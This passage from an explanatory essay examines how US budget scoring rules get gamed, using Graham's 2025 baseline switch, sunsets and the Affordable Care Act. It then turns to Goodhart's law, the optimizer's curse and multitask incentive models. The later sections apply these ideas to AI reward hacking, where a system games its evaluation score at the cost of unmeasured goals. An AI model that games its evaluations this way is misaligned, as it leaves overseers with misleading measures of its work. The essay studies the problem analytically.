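| Baseline for the first law | Baseline for the extension | First score, $ billion | Second score, $ billion | Total counted, $ billion |
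|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Current law | 100 | 900 | **1,000** |
| Current policy | Current policy | 1,000 | 0 | **1,000** |
| Current law | Current policy | 100 | 0 | **100** |

Either baseline counts the full $1 trillion if Congress uses it throughout, but switching baselines, as in the last row, leaves $900 billion out of every score.

Presidents of both parties had tried this before 2025. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) describes how George W. Bush's later budgets assumed that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 would continue, so making them permanent appeared to cost nothing. Extending them for only a few years would have counted as a revenue gain. Peter Orszag, then the director of CBO, objected in 2007 that this would make the costs "disappear" from the process. Two years later Orszag was Barack Obama's budget director, and the Obama budgets built many of the same tax cuts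 into their baseline. They included the cuts for high earners, which Obama opposed, so that letting those cuts lapse counted as new revenue.

Congress exempted the cost of the Bush tax cuts from the PAYGO rules when it extended them in 2010 and again when it made most of them permanent in 2013. The exemptions didn't change CBO's official baseline, and both bills needed 60 votes in the Senate. Changing the baseline for a reconciliation bill would take fewer votes.

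### Two scores for one law

The individual provisions of the 2017 law were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans again controlled both chambers and the presidency. Graham was now chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, and the budget resolution that the Senate took up that spring let him use "more realistic assumptions regarding current tax policy", as The Hill's *Senate budget blueprint empowers GOP chair* reported. He announced that current policy would be the baseline for taxes.

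JCT estimated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and the chairman added that cost to the baseline, according to the notes in CBO's *Cost Estimate* (2025). CBO then measured the bill against the adjusted baseline. The resolution nominally allowed up to $2 trillion of new borrowing, but the total was $5.8 trillion with the cost of extending the tax cuts included (the American Action Forum's *Unpacking the Senate’s Updated Budget Resolution*).

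CBO also published an estimate against its usual baseline. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked what that estimate meant for the Finance Committee's part of the bill, which contained the tax cuts and large cuts in health spending. CBO answered on June 29, 2025, in a two-page letter, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025). The table shows the letter's figures beside those for the whole law as enacted, which come from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

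| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Against current law | Against the Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance title, Senate draft of June 2025 | up nearly $3.5 trillion | down $0.3 trillion |
| Does the Finance title raise deficits after 2034? | yes | no |
| Whole law as enacted | up $3.4 trillion | **down $366 billion** |

Both columns cover the same policies and use the same forecasts of their effects. For the enacted law, they differ by just under $3.8 trillion, which is essentially the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts.

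Merkley had chosen the questions to match the Byrd rule. The Finance Committee could add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits within the window, and its provisions could not add to deficits afterwards. The Finance title failed both tests against current law but passed both against Graham's baseline, so Republicans could make the 2017 tax cuts permanent with a simple majority. If the Senate had used current law, they would have had to rewrite large parts of the bill, according to The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*.

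### Who decides which score counts

The Byrd rule doesn't specify a baseline or, as the Manhattan Institute points out, even the length of the budget window. The Senate generally leaves questions of budget arithmetic to the Budget Committee's chairman. Graham relied on section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, which makes the committee's estimates the basis for enforcing budget rules. "Determining the baseline is my job, not anybody else's," he told reporters in April (Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025)).

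Democrats wanted the parliamentarian to rule on the question, but Graham declined to attend a meeting with her. Republican staff circulated a report from 2022 in which Bernie Sanders, then the committee's chairman, had said that the committee "makes the call on questions of numbers" (Washington Examiner's *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry ‘hypocrisy’*). Sanders's remark supports the view that the chairman decides which estimate to use, but it is less clear that it also covers a change of baseline.

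When the dispute reached the floor, Senator Bill Hagerty, who was presiding, announced that the chair would rely on the Budget Committee's determinations. This meant that no budget objection would succeed unless Graham agreed that the bill broke the rules (The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies*). Democrats then forced a vote, which they lost.

A drafter who adds a sunset still has to accept the scorekeeper's method, but Graham could choose the method. In the earlier housing example, the equivalent would be a department head who tells the grading program to treat a favoured plan's main cost as already spent, instead of looking for a plan that gets a good grade. CBO's estimators stayed independent and published both figures, but this did not help the minority because Graham, as chairman, decided which figure the rules would use.

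### New tax breaks with new end dates

The 2025 law made most of the 2017 tax cuts permanent and added four new ones that end after 2028. Workers can deduct tips and some overtime pay from their taxable income, older people get an extra deduction, and buyers of new American-made cars can deduct the interest on their loans.

At Merkley's request, CBO reported the effect of making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent. JCT estimated that this would add $789 billion to deficits through 2034, not counting interest (NewsNation). The American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* gives $858 billion, apparently with interest, which would bring the law's total cost to $5 trillion.

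The Senate's score assumed that old temporary tax cuts would continue and that new ones would end. CBO's yearly figures for the June draft show the effect. Against Graham's baseline, the Finance title lost $825 billion of revenue in the first five years and only about $40 billion in the next five. Expiring tax breaks must account for much of the difference.

Under a current-policy baseline, the enacted law appeared to reduce deficits by $366 billion. If the baseline had treated both groups of provisions alike, with the ten new ones also counted as permanent, the law would have appeared to increase deficits by roughly $420 billion. The claim that the law reduced the deficit therefore depended on using a current-policy baseline and on treating the new provisions as temporary, and the second choice is harder to defend. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly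 Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) is a partisan document, but it rightly calls the assumptions about expiring policies "internally inconsistent".

### Is the current-policy baseline fairer?

Republicans who supported the new baseline had a serious argument. If Congress can renew food stamps without any apparent cost, they said, renewing a tax cut should not score as trillions in new debt. CBO already assumes that many expiring spending programs will continue, and in January 2025 this assumption added $1.8 trillion to projected spending over the following decade. Among other departures from current law, CBO must assume that Social Security will pay full benefits after its main trust fund runs out in 2033, which added $1.4 trillion.

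The current-law projection was also unrealistic, because few people in Washington expected Congress to let taxes rise for most households in 2026. Gale and Orszag, who strongly opposed the Bush tax cuts, had made a similar point in 2003. They thought CBO should treat expiring tax cuts the way it treats expiring spending, at least in prominently published alternative projections.

The main reply is that CBO generally scores a new spending program of this kind as permanent when Congress creates it, even if the law has an end date, as Kysar explains. The first score already counts the later years, so it is reasonable not to count them again at renewal (second row of the table above). The 2017 tax cuts were treated differently (third row). Their end dates lowered the first score, and at renewal the scorekeepers had to assume that the cuts would have continued past those dates anyway.

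The reply is the stronger argument, but it applies to the switch and not to the current-policy baseline itself.

If Congress had also used a current-policy baseline in 2017, the tax cuts would have been scored as permanent from the start. They would then have exceeded the $1.5 trillion limit and broken the Byrd rule, so Republicans would have had to shrink them or find offsets.

### Can temporary laws restrain deficits?

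George Yin, a law professor who once led JCT's staff, argues that permanent laws hide more of their cost than temporary ones, which reverses the usual criticism of sunsets. He makes this argument in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (2009) and in a shorter essay. Congress scores a permanent law once, for ten years, and never has to count the costs after that, whereas it has to score a temporary law again at every renewal.

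Yin's main example in *Temporary Laws, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* is the research credit, which Congress created in 1981 and then usually renewed for a year or two at a time. The credit cost about $8 billion a year, and at each renewal Congress had to find the money or accept a larger deficit. Yin thinks this crowded out other spending. If the credit had been permanent from the start, its cost would soon have become part of the baseline, and Congress would not have had to vote for it again.

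The Medicare drug benefit of 2003, by contrast, was a permanent program. It scored at about $400 billion over ten years, while Medicare's trustees later put the present value of all its future costs at $17.2 trillion. Yin notes that if Congress repealed the benefit after ten years, the repeal would score as a saving, probably of more than $400 billion, so the program would appear to have saved money overall even though it had cost $400 billion.

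The arithmetic is sound only if the baseline assumes at each renewal that temporary laws will expire on schedule. Kysar objected in 2011 that Congress controls the baseline and would be under pressure to change it just when a large renewal came due. She also expected renewing a tax cut to be easier than passing a new one, because people mind losing a tax break more than they welcome gaining one.

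The 2025 law supports most of Kysar's objection. Renewing the 2017 tax cuts was the largest possible test of Yin's argument, and the Senate enforced its rules using a score that left out the cost. The PAYGO scorecards did record a large cost for the 2025 laws, $444 billion a year on the ten-year scorecard (White House, 2026), but Congress then reset the scorecards. The research credit is no longer a good example either, because Congress made it permanent in 2015 and exempted the cost from PAYGO.

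Part of Yin's argument still holds. If the 2017 tax cuts had been permanent, Congress would not have had to vote on them in 2025, and CBO would not have published its $3.4 trillion estimate. An expiry date can also lead to an actual tax increase. In 2013 Congress let some of the Bush tax cuts lapse for the highest earners, which would have been harder if it had needed to repeal them. But the expiry dates had allowed larger tax cuts in the first place. Temporary laws seem to make Congress more accountable for their cost, but they restrain deficits only if the majority does not change the baseline.

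### The baseline after 2025

Republicans had little occasion to use the tax baseline again in their 2026 reconciliation plans, because it hides the cost of extending tax cuts and these plans didn't extend any. The bill they took up in June was for immigration agencies, and the next package was also mainly about spending. The Senate resolution for that package, published in August, allowed up to $150 billion for defence, farm aid, voter identification and other purposes without requiring offsets. It gave instructions to eleven committees but not to the Finance Committee, which writes tax law (Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026)).

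Republican leaders put off the vote in August because they lacked support. In mid-November the Budget Committee's new chairman, Ron Johnson, still hoped to pass a resolution before Democrats took control of Congress (Political Wire, *Johnson Hopes for ‘Relatively Simple’ GOP Spending Bill*, 2026). A Democratic chairman could cite Graham's precedent to extend expiring tax credits at no apparent cost, or return to a current-law baseline, which would make Republican tax cuts look expensive to renew. The deductions for tips and overtime expire after 2028. Extending them through reconciliation could be scored as a large new cost or as no cost, depending on who chairs the committee by then.

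## Do scores change what gets written into law?

A few odd provisions, such as a pension premium moved forward by one month, don't show how much scores shape legislation in general. If lawmakers mostly pass the bills they wanted anyway and adjust some dates at the end, budget scoring is only a mild warning about AI advice.

No one has compared bills that Congress drafted with scores to similar bills it drafted without them, which would be a clean test. The evidence comes instead from people who write bills and from the history of particular provisions, some of which became law despite terrible scores.

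### What drafters report

The law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck interviewed congressional staff about how they draft bills and what they assume about the judges who will read them. The second part of their study, *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, came out in 2014. According to Cross and Gluck's *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, the sample included committee staff, several people from JCT, and 28 from the Offices of Legislative Counsel, which write the text of most federal bills.

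Sarin reports that the drafters often named CBO's estimates as a reason for revising a bill or leaving its wording ambiguous. One said that in tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score". Another said that drafters have a number in advance and then "work back and retrofit the policy to the score".

The second remark is valuable because it shows that the number came first, and it comes from someone who fitted the bill to that number. But an interview can't establish how different the law would otherwise have been. Drafters are retrofitting both when they trim a subsidy until the bill fits its limit and when they add a fake expiry date, but only the fake expiry date games the score. We also can't tell from one quotation how many colleagues would say the same. And staff who turn other people's plans into legal text may never hear of ideas dropped earlier.

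Other insiders give similar accounts. Joyce (2021), who once worked at CBO and wrote a history of it, told a House committee in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* that some sponsors change a policy after seeing an estimate, while others design it for the score from the start. He considers the Affordable Care Act of 2010 the best example. President Obama had said that he would not sign a health bill that added to the deficit. In December 2008 CBO had published a guide to how it would treat the main elements of a health reform, and a volume of options with their costs, so drafters knew much of how their bill would be scored before they began.

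A CBO estimate may be the reason the Affordable Care Act included one of its most disputed provisions, the penalty for people without health insurance. Kling (2017), in *The Congressional Budget Office and the Demand for Pseudoscience*, quotes the health policy writer Avik Roy, who says that Obama had opposed such a mandate and that the law included one because CBO expected it to raise coverage by 16 million people. The mandate is a poor example of a gimmick, though, because it also had the ordinary purpose of bringing healthy customers into the insurance market.

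Lindsay Owens, a former congressional aide, described in The American Prospect (2023) how scoring affects people's habits. One office that interviewed Owens for a job asked for a policy that would raise families' retirement savings without any net federal spending. Owens passed the test, and later wrote several bills and amendments that reached the president's desk, with a combined net cost of zero. Owens now runs an advocacy group that wants scorekeepers to have less influence, so this account comes from one side of the debate. But the test does show that the office was already selecting for the ability to write for the score when it hired staff.

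### Policies that score badly

Sarin worries more about policies that scoring rules make look worse than they are. She thinks the scorekeepers are honest but their rules are one-sided, so the process can be "neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs". Her main examples are a tax credit for families, tax enforcement and high-skilled immigration.

In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit for one year, to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for older children, and let families too poor to owe income tax receive the full credit. JCT put the cost at $110 billion. The Census Bureau found that child poverty fell by 46 percent, to a record low of about 5 percent. When a Republican congressman asked what a permanent version would cost, JCT estimated $1.25 trillion over ten years. It added $113 billion to account for slower economic growth, mainly because it expected parents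 to work less. JCT said its models did not include any long-run benefit from reducing child poverty.

Sarin contrasts this with a 2008 estimate by the economist Harry Holzer and colleagues that child poverty costs the United States nearly 4 percent of its output every year, through lower productivity, more crime and worse health. She acknowledges that they couldn't separate the effect of low income from the other conditions that tend to come with growing up poor. The figure suggests that the omitted benefit could be large, but it is not an estimate of what a bigger credit would return.

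Congress let the larger credit lapse, and child poverty more than doubled in 2022. Opponents had cited the cost and the predicted loss of work. But Senator Joe Manchin also wanted a work requirement, which suggests his objections went beyond the cost. Researchers had measured the benefits while families were receiving the money, so lawmakers could have known about them without an official score. And in 2017 Congress had raised the same credit from $1,000 to $2,000 per child, although JCT scored that change at $570 billion.

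Official scores show new money for tax enforcement as adding to the deficit even when it is expected to reduce it, because the scorekeeping guidelines count the spending but not the taxes it recovers. In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) $80 billion. CBO expected an investment of that size to bring in about $200 billion over ten years, but under the guidelines none of that revenue could count as deficit reduction.

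Sarin, who worked on unpaid taxes at the Treasury, thinks even $200 billion is far too low. She argues that CBO allows too little for deterrence, meaning the extra tax people pay because they fear an audit. If deterrence brings in as much as the enforcement work itself, her yearly figures total about $1 trillion by year ten. If it brings in three times as much, they total $1.7 trillion. By year twenty her higher estimate is 25 times CBO's figure, but that ratio is misleading because CBO's series drops to zero after the first decade, while Sarin assumes the IRS will still have money to maintain the new staff and computers.

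In *Spending Money To Make Money*, Levy blames the guidelines for Congress's habit of underfunding enforcement. They probably contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because they were in place both while the IRS's budget fell by more than 20 percent in real terms over a decade and when Congress added the $80 billion.

The immigration example links a score to a decision most directly. The America COMPETES Act of 2022 would have exempted foreigners with doctorates in science and engineering from the limits on green cards, which give permanent residence. CBO estimated that the bill's high-skilled immigration provisions would cost $3.4 billion over ten years. The exemption didn't become law. A congressional source told Forbes that the House Rules Committee refused to allow a vote on the exemption because CBO put its cost at $1 billion.

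CBO's method made a big difference here. In 2014 it had scored another bill to admit more skilled workers, and that time it counted the taxes that almost a million additional residents would pay. It estimated a net saving of $110 billion.

Even so, $100 million a year is very little in the federal budget, and an opponent of immigration might prefer to blame the score. Owens describes aides who avoid discussing a proposal by saying that their boss would love to support it but must first see CBO's estimate. Ordinary members struggle to get one, so the answer works as a refusal. In such cases the score is an excuse for a decision someone has already made.

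Sarin is right that counting a program's costs but not its returns makes the program look worse, however careful the estimators are. It is less certain that the rules bias legislation as a whole against active government. Her cases illustrate the problem, but they are not a sample of what Congress considers. Some scoring rules also favour spending, such as the one that lets Congress renew food stamps at no apparent cost.

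Kling, an economist who worked at CBO in its first year, thinks scores bias Congress in the opposite direction. He thinks confident forecasts hide the chance that a program will fail or that debt will become dangerous, so Congress intervenes and borrows too readily. Sarin and Kling can't both be right about the net direction of the bias, but they agree that a single figure leads lawmakers to neglect other things they should consider.

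### The trouble with a single number

Kling mainly complains that politicians and journalists treat an uncertain forecast as a scientific fact. CBO admits the uncertainty, but its readers want one number. In 2010, for instance, CBO forecast how many people would buy insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces. The forecast was 30 percent too high, although it was better than those of many other prominent forecasters.

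Sarin's work on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, shows how much a score can depend on one assumption. People can put off selling, so a higher tax rate leads to fewer sales. JCT assumes that if the tax rate rose by 10 percent, taxable gains would fall by about 7 percent. On that basis, it estimated that raising the top rate to 25 percent would bring in $123 billion over ten years. Sarin's team changed only that assumption and found that the increase would raise $232 billion if gains fell by 5 percent instead of 7, and lose $1 billion if they fell by 9 percent. Published studies support a wide range of values.

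Kling would like CBO to publish a table of results for different conditions, such as weak growth combined with high interest rates. He believes this would make lawmakers more cautious and scores harder to game. Joyce replies that supporters of a bill would quote the low end of any range and opponents the high end. The budget rules need a single figure, but the public debate doesn't have to rely on it so heavily.

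### Would it help to score more effects?

Unlike dynamic scores, conventional scores leave out a bill's effects on the wider economy, which amounts to estimating them at zero. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024), in *Dynamic Scoring*, use a small example to show when a real estimate would be more accurate than zero. Suppose the omitted effects of four bills turn out to be −1, 0, 1 and 2. The last column gives the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

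| Method | Estimates for the four bills | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the effect out | 0, 0, 0, 0 | **1.2** |
| Right order, cautious sizes | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | **0.6** |
| Right order, exaggerated sizes | −3, −1, 2, 4 | **1.6** |

A cautious estimate of an effect halves the error that comes from ignoring it, but an exaggerated estimate is worse than ignoring it. Dynamic scoring therefore makes sense where economists have good evidence about the direction and rough size of an effect. Elmendorf and his co-authors think economists often have such evidence, for example on income tax rates and immigration. They add that conventional scores already include equally uncertain guesses about behaviour.

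Time is the more serious obstacle, since CBO and JCT provide thousands of private estimates a year in addition to the published ones. When CBO studied three ways of cutting food stamps, it needed a detailed analysis just to tell whether some of them would make people work more or less. A House rule calls for dynamic estimates, where practicable, of bills with gross budget effects above 0.25 percent of national output in any year, now roughly $70 billion to $100 billion. Very few of the roughly 2,700 estimates that the three economists examined reached that level.

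Dynamic estimates don't always give sponsors what they hope for. JCT produced both conventional and dynamic estimates for four large tax bills between 2015 and 2018. Counting economic growth reduced the bills' expected cost by between 5 and 26 percent, the most for the 2017 tax law, so none of them came close to paying for itself.

Sarin objects that Congress uses dynamic scoring selectively. Republicans promoted it because it makes tax cuts look cheaper, and the House rule exempts appropriations bills, which fund much public investment. Elmendorf and colleagues suggest that Congress could instead choose policy areas, such as research, and apply dynamic scoring to both the tax breaks and the spending in each. This would remove the bias toward tax breaks in those areas, but a dynamic score would still measure effects on the federal budget, so a fall in child poverty would count only if it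 changed tax revenue or spending.

Joyce agrees that Congress should weigh such benefits but doesn't want CBO to put a dollar value on them. He argues that benefits are even harder to estimate than costs, and that an agency that weighed benefits against costs would come close to recommending policies. It could then lose the trust of one party or the other.

### When scores restrain Congress

Scores can also make lawmakers more careful with money. According to Joyce, CBO's influence on overall budget policy was greatest in the 1990s, when Congress passed several packages to reduce the deficit and the government then ran surpluses for four years. Its influence has been weaker since, because Congress has cared less about deficits. Scores seem to strengthen an existing wish to save money more than they create one. The Affordable Care Act fits this pattern, since Obama's promise gave the score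 so much force.

Pressure to find an offset doesn't guarantee that the offset is real. Congress repeatedly cancelled scheduled cuts in Medicare's payments to doctors, and sponsors often looked for ways to cover the cost. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget has criticised two bills on doctors' pay for relying on gimmicks. Its report on gimmicks says that Obama's budget for 2012 counted $315 billion in savings from offsets for future bills on doctors' pay without naming any of the offsets.

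The Affordable Care Act contained an offset of this kind. It set up a long-term care insurance program that would collect premiums early and pay most benefits later, so the program appeared to save money within the ten-year window. Kling calls this the law's most blatant piece of gaming. The program never started, because the law also required it to be financially sound for 75 years and the administration couldn't show that it would be.

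Scores influence the form of a major law much more than whether Congress passes it. A majority that wants a law badly enough can pass it with almost any score, as the tax laws of 2017 and 2025 showed. But Republicans would have had little reason to put end dates on popular tax cuts in 2017, or to change the baseline used to measure the law's cost in 2025, if the official score hadn't mattered.

### Two harms, with different evidence

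There is strong evidence that scores cause lawmakers to add deceptive provisions. The provisions are in enacted laws, their dates match the budget window, and some sponsors have admitted what they were for. The political scientist Allen Schick told Congress in 2005 that scoring had created "a cottage industry on Capitol Hill" and among lobbyists for structuring bills to get the desired number. The interviews with drafters also support this conclusion. There is no good estimate of how common such provisions are.

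The evidence that scores cause Congress to drop good policies is weaker, partly because abandoned ideas leave few records. Owens describes committee chairs who refuse any amendment that costs money, which kills proposals before CBO has seen them. Nobody can count those proposals or find out which would have passed otherwise. In better-documented cases, such as the child tax credit, lawmakers had other reasons to object. The green card exemption is the best example, but the evidence for it comes from one unnamed source.

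This second harm could still be more serious in some cases. Moving the pension premium forward did little harm beyond some trouble for employers. About five million more children fell into poverty when the larger child tax credit ended, and if the score was even a small part of the reason it ended, scoring did far more damage there than in the pension case. The difference in evidence would apply to AI advice too. The housing director in the earlier example could inspect the top-rated plans for tricks, but would never see the plans the AI system left out because they would have graded badly.

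## Why does optimising a partial score harm what it leaves out?

Budget offices and AI developers both rely on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for their goals. A ten-year deficit estimate is a proxy for the state of the government's finances, and a grade based on cost and the number of people housed is a proxy for the quality of a housing plan. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, because both have to turn what they want into terms that others will act on, and those terms leave out part of what they want.

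### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s many central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Of the several ways to count money, each country tended to choose the one that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown was worst for the counts that central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. He had only limited observations behind this claim and, by his own account (reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law*, 2018), meant it as a throwaway line. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

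Goodhart mentions two ways people cause the collapse. The people the authorities want to control change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they see.

A budget score chosen for its excellent record probably owed part of that record to luck, so some of its later decline would have happened even if nobody had targeted it.

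The law therefore covers at least two effects. *Selection* means that the option with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high. *Diversion* means that people move effort or money from things the score omits to things it counts. (Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists.) The two effects need separate treatment because selection can mislead people about a choice that is still the right one, while diversion makes the outcome worse.

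### Selection and the optimizer's curse

Suppose a department scores ten drafts of a plan and adopts the one with the highest score. The scores are right on average, but each contains some error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen draft will still, on average, be worth less than its score.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the highest-scoring draft with the draft that is truly best. The highest-scoring draft scores at least as high as the best draft, but its true value is no higher. Its score therefore overstates its value by at least as much as the best draft's score does. Because the best draft's overstatement averages zero, the highest score is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the draft that received it.

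The overstatement depends on how many drafts compete. If all the drafts are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the winning score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three drafts and 1.54 with ten.

Drafts usually differ in quality, which reduces the problem. Let true value and scoring error be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Since the two vary equally, on average half of any score is merit and half is error:

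$$E[\text{true value} \mid \text{score} = S] = \frac{S}{2}$$

The best of ten scores averages about 2.2, so the winner is really worth 1.1. The same calculation for larger numbers of drafts gives:

| Drafts scored | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | **1.1** |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | **1.8** |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | **2.3** |
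| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | **2.7** |

The winner's true value rises all the way down the table, so trying more drafts helps, and the top-scoring draft is still the best one to pick. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The harm comes when someone relies on the number, for example by writing a city budget around the winner's predicted savings. The overstatement also grows slowly. An AI system that produces a thousand times as many drafts as a human team makes it only two and a half times as large.

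By the same reasoning, if sponsors in Congress try several versions of a bill and keep the one with the lowest estimated cost, enacted bills should cost more on average than CBO estimated, even if CBO's estimates are unbiased and nobody has written a gimmick into a bill.

It is hard to say how much more, because different versions of one bill share many of their errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the chosen option usually looks better than it is. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50 percent and the overstatement averages zero. A mistaken forecast of interest rates that affects all versions of a bill equally does not favour any of them.

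The curse also weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their three-option example, the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. They first put the overstatement at 0.22 and later corrected it to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

Their remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and pull it toward the value expected beforehand. In the table above, that means halving every score. The ranking stays the same if all the errors are equally large, but it can change if they are not. Suppose plan A scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, and plan B scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 2. A's score shrinks by half to 1.5, and B's by four fifths to 0.8, so A is the better choice despite its lower original score.

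### When extra drafts make the winner worse

Selection is fairly harmless in these examples because very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one draft in a thousand contains a loophole that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its true value. A department that scores ten drafts will rarely see one, and its winner is worth 1.1 on average, as before. With 100 drafts, the winner is worth 1.6 on average. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the loophole, and such a draft almost always wins, so the average true value of the winner falls to 1.0. With 10,000 drafts, the average is about 1.1, no better than with ten.

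El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. They treat the score as the true value plus an error and study how the two are related among the highest-scoring options. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation weakens among the top options, but extremely slowly. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the correlation can turn negative, so that choosing still higher scores lowers the true value. For errors of that kind, they suggest as a rough limit that even when the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.99, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than the top 14 percent, whereas taking the best of 10,000 drafts selects the top 0.01 percent.

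They mostly assume that errors have nothing to do with merit, which is doubtful for anything written to be scored. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For normal distributions, the share of a high score that is real merit comes to

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

where *a* is the variance of true value, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance. With *a* and *b* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 0, this is the one half used above. Majka and El-Mhamdi require merit to vary more than error, which keeps the share positive. Without that condition it can be negative. If merit has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the share is −1/4, and a draft that scores 4 is worth −1 on average. This happens when the worst drafts have the most inflated scores, as one might expect if sponsors put the most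 work into disguising the plans that need it most.

### Diversion: effort moves to the measured task

So far the department has only chosen among drafts it was given. Usually the people being scored also decide what to work on. The standard model of how they respond comes from labour economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill the basic skills in the test.

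In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. Putting more effort into one task usually makes it harder to put effort into the others, because the worker has limited time and attention.

Their sharpest result concerns a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and without any care the job is worthless. For a flat fee, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between punctuality and care. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on care reduces the bonus, so the contractor puts all the effort into punctuality, however small the bonus is. The best contract therefore pays a flat fee and no bonus.

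The result is extreme because the contractor is indifferent between the tasks and would do decent work without a bonus. If the contractor did nothing without one, a flat fee would be useless. In less extreme cases some bonus is worth paying. If the measurements are exact, the best rate is

$$\text{bonus} = B_1 - d \times B_2$$

where $B_1$ is the value of an hour of measured work, $B_2$ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. Say an hour of measured work is worth 30 dollars and an hour of unmeasured work 50. If each measured hour displaces 0.4 hours of the other work, the best bonus is 10 dollars. If it displaces 0.6 hours, the best bonus is zero. But *d* can also be negative. Good preparation for a test may make it easier to teach other things, and if each measured hour adds 0.2 hours of the unmeasured work, the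 bonus should rise to 40 dollars, more than the measured work is worth on its own.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence. Franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of measuring a restaurant's long-term value. An owner has a reason to protect that value anyway, whereas a manager on commission might let it decline. The pattern fits their theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

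### A worked example

Suppose a government has 100 units of money to divide between a scored good *s* and an unscored good *u*. Each has diminishing returns, so let the score be √s and total welfare be √s + √u. An even split gives a score of 7.1 and welfare of 14.1. Moving all the money to the scored good raises the score to 10 and cuts welfare to 10. Pension smoothing similarly moved money from years the score left out to years it counted.

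Halving every score corrected the overstatement in the selection example, but no discount will fix the problem here, because the plan that spends everything on *s* would still come first.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. Reward hacking is their subject, meaning that a system raises its measured score in ways its designers did not intend. In their model, a share λ of the system's behaviour follows the score and the rest follows the designer's real goal. They prove that whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation omits something valuable, the system does worse by the real goal than it could have done, and under fairly simple conditions it puts too little effort into whatever is missing. Applied to the square-root example, with the score counting as much as the real goal does, their formula gives:

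| Share of behaviour that follows the score (λ) | Spent on *s* | Spent on *u* | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | **14.14** |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | **13.42** |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | **10.95** |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | **10.00** |

A system that is half driven by the score loses only 5 percent of the possible welfare, so a proof that there will always be some distortion doesn't show that the distortion is large. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, which resembles asking an AI adviser the same question again without the criteria.

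They also expect evaluation to fall behind as systems get more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and each pair may need its own check.

They go too far in arguing that a single overall grade gives the system only one dimension of feedback and so leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled. In the example above, √s + √u is also a single number, yet a system that maximised it would split the money perfectly. A score causes harm by leaving goods out, however many numbers it reports.

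### How bad can it get?

The square-root example has a worst case, since welfare cannot fall below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when there is no such limit. Their model makes these assumptions:

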